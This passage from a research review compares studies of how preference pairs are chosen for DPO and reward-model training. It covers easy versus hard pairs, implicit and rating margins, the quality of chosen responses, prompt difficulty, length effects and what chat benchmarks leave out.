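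The settings also matter. When Peng and colleagues varied the exponent and the threshold for the base Llama model, only the combination they adopted, an exponent of 3 and a threshold of 0.8, beat SimPO's Arena-Hard score of 23.4%, and it did so by half a point. An exponent of 10 gave 17.1%. The larger Arena-Hard gains on the other models are better evidence, since the exponent stayed at 3 for all of them.

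### Against filtering at equal compute

There is no good evidence that ordering or weighting pairs beats plain filtering at equal compute. In the closest comparison for ordering, filtering did better. Gao and colleagues trained on all pairs from easy to hard, and performance fell once training reached the hard pairs. Stopping such a run halfway is the same as running Selective DPO on half the pairs, apart from the learning-rate schedule, so continuing the run used more compute and made the model worse.

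For weighting, both papers mainly compare against other losses trained on the same data. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Selective DPO did slightly better than WPO, a weighted loss. But Selective DPO used three and a half training passes, and its length-controlled gains over DPO disappeared in the later rerun.

Weighting adds little compute by comparison. FocalPO uses only numbers that DPO already computes. Uni-DPO increased the total number of operations by less than a thousandth of a percent, although getting the judge's scores beforehand is an added expense. An equal-compute test against one Selective DPO run could therefore give a weighted loss several passes over all the pairs, provided the extra passes didn't cause overfitting.

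Discarding and reweighting can also be combined. For their maths experiments, Peng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem, dropped problems on which all eight were wrong, and kept only pairs whose chosen answer was correct and had a higher reward-model score than the rejected one. After training on the same 20,000 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 49.5% across eight benchmarks with Uni-DPO, 45.7% with SimPO and 42.1% with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 56.8%, 53.7% and 51.6%, respectively. Giving extra weight to pairs the model hasn't learned is much safer here than on UltraFeedback, because checking against the known answer has already removed most of the wrong labels.

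## Why do the studies disagree?

Qi and colleagues got better chat models by training on the 10% of each dataset with the lowest implicit margins than by training on a random 10%. Gao and colleagues got better chat models by discarding the half of UltraFeedback with the highest held-out loss than by training on all of it. A low margin means a high loss, so Qi and colleagues kept the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues removed.

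Both results could be true, because Gao and colleagues never trained on the hardest tenth alone, and Qi and colleagues never trained on the easiest half. But a developer can't follow both pieces of advice, and other researchers are divided too. The table compares the main experiments, including those in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* by Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind ActiveDPO.

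| Study | Score | Pairs kept | Selector | Trained models (billions of parameters) | Benchmark | Random control | Which pairs did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diwan and colleagues | Reference gap, absolute | Widest 21–70% | Reference model | 7–8 | MT-Bench | No | Wide gaps |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin, signed | Lowest 10% | Separately aligned 8B model | 8 | AlpacaEval 2 | Yes | Low margins |
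| Gao and colleagues | Held-out loss, signed | Lowest 50% | Copies of the trained model | 7–9 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | No | Low loss |
| Deng and colleagues | Implicit and external margins, signed | Highest 10% | 3B model and a reward model | 7–14 | AlpacaEval 2 | Yes | Large margins |
| Huang and colleagues | External minus implicit margin, both absolute | Highest 40% | Trained model and a reward model | 8–9 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Yes | Wide external, narrow implicit margins |
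| LossDiff-IRM | Implicit margin and loss difference, signed | Middle 52–64% | Copies of the trained model | 0.4–8 | AlpacaEval prompts | Yes | The middle |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Rating difference, never negative | 5,000 from each third | GPT-4's ratings | 8 | AlpacaEval 2 | No | Large differences |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward difference, absolute | Widest 40–60% | Reward model trained on the same pairs | 3–7 | GPT-4 comparisons on HH-RLHF | Yes | Wide differences |

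Only Qi and colleagues found that the hardest pairs worked best. But each row uses a different score, so the results can't simply be counted as seven against one.

### A test with known rewards

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR) tests the question most directly. It assumes access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and treats a pair as easier when the gap between its two responses' true rewards is wider.

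According to the abstract, easier pairs gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO. The advantage was greatest for small starting models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute. The abstract gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

If the oracle also determines which response counts as chosen, none of the labels are wrong, so mislabelling can't explain why the easier pairs did better. That would be an advance on the UltraFeedback experiments.

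However, the oracle test concerns reward gaps, not likelihoods. A pair can have a large true reward gap and a very low implicit margin because the model hasn't learned what makes the chosen response better. Wibisono and colleagues would call that pair easy, while Qi and colleagues would call it hard. Peng and colleagues found the two kinds of gap almost unrelated on UltraFeedback, so the hardest tenth by implicit margin would contain nearly as many pairs with large score differences as a random tenth. The oracle result is therefore strong evidence against training on near-ties in quality, but only weak evidence against Qi and colleagues' selection method.

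### Why wide gaps might reduce error

Lin and colleagues give a theoretical argument for wide gaps, based on the fact that most pairs have only one label. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let $p$ be the share of labellers who would agree with the label. With unlimited labels, the loss on the pair would be

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

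With a single label it is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. The two losses differ by $(1-p)\Delta$, so the mean squared error over a dataset is the average of $(1-p)^2 \Delta^2$. Lin and colleagues write this average as a product:

$$\text{error} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\big] \times \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

The bracket is small when labellers mostly agree and when their agreement varies little from pair to pair. Lin and colleagues conclude that the best pairs have large and consistent reward differences.

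The product is valid only if $p$ and $\Delta$ are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues estimate $p$ as $\sigma(\Delta)$. The squared error on a single pair is then $(\Delta\,\sigma(-\Delta))^2$, which is zero for a tie, rises to about 0.08 at a difference of 1.3 and falls to 0.005 at a difference of 4. Near-ties therefore cause less error than moderately clear pairs. The derivation gives a reason to prefer very clear pairs to moderately clear ones, but no reason to discard ties.

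Their experiments are more convincing. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the same pairs by the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest differences. They then used reinforcement learning to tune a language model against the new reward model. For DPO, they ranked pairs by the absolute implicit margin of a model already trained on the dataset. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. The table shows the win rates in percent, with the share of pairs in brackets.

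| Model and method | Before | All pairs | Random | Widest differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

Selection beat random choice by 6 to 11 points. With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues report the best of several shares for both the random and the selected pairs, so the comparison between those two is fair, but comparing either with the full dataset puts the full dataset at a disadvantage.

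Bad labels cause much of the trouble with near-ties in this dataset. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 512 of the training pairs, 12 times each. GPT-4's choices matched 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the widest differences, but less than half in the fifth with the narrowest. When the researchers trained reward models on the narrowest pairs first, accuracy fell below 50%.

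The reward models trained on wide differences were no more accurate on test pairs than those trained on random subsets, but they put a larger distance between the two scores. In reinforcement learning, larger reward differences act like a lower beta. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, some of the gain could come from this effect rather than from more accurate scoring.

### The same score, opposite results

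A study of rating gaps can disagree with a study of likelihoods because they define "hard" differently. But that doesn't explain why Qi and colleagues disagree with Deng and colleagues. Both teams ranked UltraFeedback pairs by signed implicit margin, trained with DPO and included random controls.

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on the tenth of pairs with the lowest margins worked slightly better than training on a random tenth. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, pairs with very negative margins did far worse than random pairs, and the gains came from the pairs with the largest margins.

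Some of the disagreement may come from how extreme a subset each team selected. Deng and colleagues' most negative pairs made up only about 3% of UltraFeedback, and Qi and colleagues' reward model did much worse when they selected fewer pairs from SHP.

Differences between the selector models may matter more. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset they were about to filter. A negative margin under such a selector means the label goes against the pattern in the rest of the dataset, which is a fairly good sign of an error. Gao and colleagues' held-out losses have the same property. Qi and colleagues' selector had learned its preferences on other data. When it misranks an UltraFeedback pair, the label may be consistent with the rest of UltraFeedback and teach something the selector's training didn't.

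This is conjecture, but it would explain why hard pairs helped in one case and hurt in the other. A fairly small experiment could test it by scoring the same pairs with both selectors, then training one model on each selection.

### Better chosen responses

Pairs with a wide gap in quality also tend to have better chosen responses. In UltraFeedback, the largest possible score difference requires a chosen response with the top score, while a tie can occur between two poor responses. A model trained on wide-gap pairs may therefore improve because the chosen responses are better, and the gap itself may matter little.

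Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this with the same Tülu 3 starting model that Qi and colleagues used. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. When they always rejected the worst response, improving the chosen one from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever response they rejected.

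Pan and colleagues then built datasets that varied the gap and the quality of the chosen responses separately. At similar gaps, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. With identical chosen responses, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. Each result is an average of three training runs, so this is fairly strong evidence that the quality of the chosen responses explains much of the apparent benefit of wide external margins.

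Their theory is less decisive. If chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_c$ and rejected ones a distribution $\pi_r$, drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The formula uses the ratio of the two distributions, so it doesn't by itself make one more important than the other. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of bad responses can differ greatly where good responses hardly ever occur, without much changing the ratio near the good responses. This is plausible when the rejected responses are clearly bad, but less so when they closely resemble the chosen ones.

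In a further experiment, comparing the best responses with the worst added little. DPO on these pairs gave a win rate of 36.5%, against 35.8% for plain supervised training on the best responses alone. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, supervised training on UltraFeedback's usual chosen responses left Llama 3 near zero. The models and recipes differ, but the quality of the imitated answers is an obvious possible reason for the gap.

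The gap must still matter, though. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO gained less from pairs in which both responses were likely to be the best than from random pairs, even though the chosen responses were excellent by design. Pan and colleagues' narrowest average gap was 1.3, so their experiments hardly cover near-ties. The largest gap may not be the best either. Pan and colleagues cite *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that moderate gaps are beneficial.

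We can still only guess how much the quality of the chosen responses matters when pairs are ranked by likelihood. It probably matters less, because implicit margins are only weakly related to ratings. Testing this would require holding the chosen responses fixed, varying the implicit margin through the rejected ones, and checking whether the effect remains.

### Hard prompts and hard pairs

A tricky maths problem can produce an easy pair if one answer is right and the other is nonsense, and a trivial prompt can produce a hard pair, such as two equally good greetings. *What Do LLMs Learn First?* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2026) therefore treats prompt complexity and response ambiguity as separate kinds of difficulty. A filter on pairs may favour certain prompts by accident, and its results may then depend on those prompts.

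Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied prompts directly:

1. The model writes ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt.
2. A reward model scores them, and a low average marks a hard prompt.
3. For training, the model writes five responses to each selected prompt, and the highest-scored and lowest-scored ones form a pair for DPO.

The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates (length-controlled / raw) after training on either the hardest quarter of the prompts or an equal number drawn at random from the rest.

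| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 18.1 / 10.9 | 24.2 / 18.8 | 29.5 / 32.1 |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 17.6 / 14.7 | 26.0 / 23.1 | 28.6 / 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 23.8 / 24.2 | 34.3 / 38.3 | 34.8 / 38.7 |

Training on hard prompts improved Tülu and Mistral less than training on easier ones, but difficulty made almost no difference for Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Llama's greater capacity. Since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same size and architecture, "capacity" has to mean how well earlier training prepared the model, not its number of parameters. This differs from Gao and colleagues' claim about larger Qwen models.

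Difficulty rankings partly matched across models, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between Tülu and Llama. The hardest quarters for these two models had more than 9,000 prompts in common, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts useful by improving their chosen responses, either by picking the best of 20 samples or by taking answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Neither method beat ordinary training on the full dataset, and one setting with the larger model's answers lowered the length-controlled win rate from 34.4% to 26.1%. Pan and colleagues' improvement came from using better chosen responses throughout a dataset, so it doesn't show that replacing only those to the hardest prompts would help.

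Researchers don't agree on what a hard prompt is, either. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, prompts rated as more difficult tended to have higher rewards for both chosen and rejected responses, so a low average reward would pick out the easy prompts. That comparison uses finished datasets with responses from many sources, while Xiao and colleagues score a single model's own attempts. *R.I.P* treats a poor rejected response and a wide reward gap as signs of a bad prompt. Filtering out such prompts raised a Llama 3.1 8B chat model's length-controlled win rate by 9.4%, although it removes the pairs that a preference for wide gaps would keep.

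The answer can also depend on the training method. On HH-RLHF, *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO reached a higher average reward when trained on 20,000 easy pairs (1.91) than on all 80,000 pairs (1.86), but PPO did best with the prompts from both easy and hard pairs. PPO uses only the prompts and has the policy write new responses, so badly matched or mislabelled responses in the dataset can't affect it at that stage.

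GRPO also works from prompts, and there "hard" means that the model rarely solves the problem. If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) attributes the success of its hardest subsets to this, because the model soon solves easy problems on every attempt. But when a problem is too hard, every attempt fails, and the rewards are again identical. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), problems of medium difficulty gave the best average scores, and training only on the hardest lowered the average by 1 to 11 points. None of this shows that a preference pair with a low margin is useful, since DPO still has a gradient when the margin is zero.

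### Longer answers

Selection can also change how long a model's answers are. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, Tülu's answers were about 40% longer after training on easier prompts than after training on hard ones. Controlling for length reduced the easier prompts' lead in win rate from 13.3 points to 5.3 for Tülu, and by about half for Mistral.

Researchers have tested the effect of response length often enough to say that it explains part of several results, probably including the raw gain in the rerun of Selective DPO, but does not explain Deng and colleagues' gain on self-generated pairs. Diwan and colleagues measured only MT-Bench scores, which have no length control, so length could have influenced their results in either direction.

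### Subsets that win whatever they contain

A subset can beat the full dataset just because training on the full dataset went badly. Random subsets containing a tenth of the data beat the full dataset in half of Qi and colleagues' comparisons, and Lin and colleagues' best random subset for Mistral beat it by 4.5 points.

Xiao and colleagues got better results from training on the easiest 30% of prompts than from training on the full dataset or a random 30%. For Tülu, the length-controlled win rates were 38.9% with the easiest prompts, 34.4% with all of them and 33.5% with the random subset. The random subset scored slightly below the full dataset on this measure for both models, and 4.7 points below it on Arena-Hard for Tülu. Xiao and colleagues chose 30% by comparing different percentages of the prompts on AlpacaEval 2, which favours their method on that benchmark, but the easiest prompts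 also gave the best Arena-Hard scores.

Comparing a selected subset with a random subset of the same size shows how much of a gain comes from selection. This comparison can't settle whether hard or easy pairs are better, because Qi et al. and Deng et al. selected pairs from opposite ends of the ranking and both beat random subsets.

### What the benchmarks leave out

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench don't report safety or truthfulness separately, so the pairs that produce the highest scores on them could still make a model less safe or less truthful.

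Pan and colleagues trained a model on pairs from Open Assistant 2, a public set of conversations, in which the chosen response was the second-worst of five. The length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 15.2%, but the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 74.3% to 66.5%. With the best chosen responses, the win rate reached 20.9%, but the IFEval score was still 2 points below its starting value.

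The gap between responses also mattered more for truthfulness than for chat. When the chosen response was always the best one in UltraFeedback, the TruthfulQA score was 62.2% with the worst response rejected and 58.7% with the second-best rejected. On the Open Assistant pairs, the difference was less than one percentage point, so the effect may be specific to UltraFeedback.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Qi and colleagues' reward models judged safety better after training on hard pairs than on the full data. But when Lin and colleagues selected pairs with wide absolute implicit margins for DPO, the win rate rose from 58.8% to 68.2% on harmlessness prompts and from 74.8% to 79.1% on helpfulness prompts. Their reward models also showed somewhat less preference for sycophantic answers after selection, though the results varied a lot with the share of pairs kept. Judging whether answers are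 safe is a different task from writing safe ones, so these findings don't directly conflict.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking on a single task. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares GRPO on hard maths problems with GRPO on a full set. Training accuracy improved much more slowly on the hard problems. But a Llama 3.2 3B model trained on the hard problems solved 89.1% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 83.4% when trained on the full set. Nobody has run the equivalent comparison for preference pairs selected by likelihood. It would show whether hard pairs widen the range of good answers a model can give even when they don't improve its typical answer.
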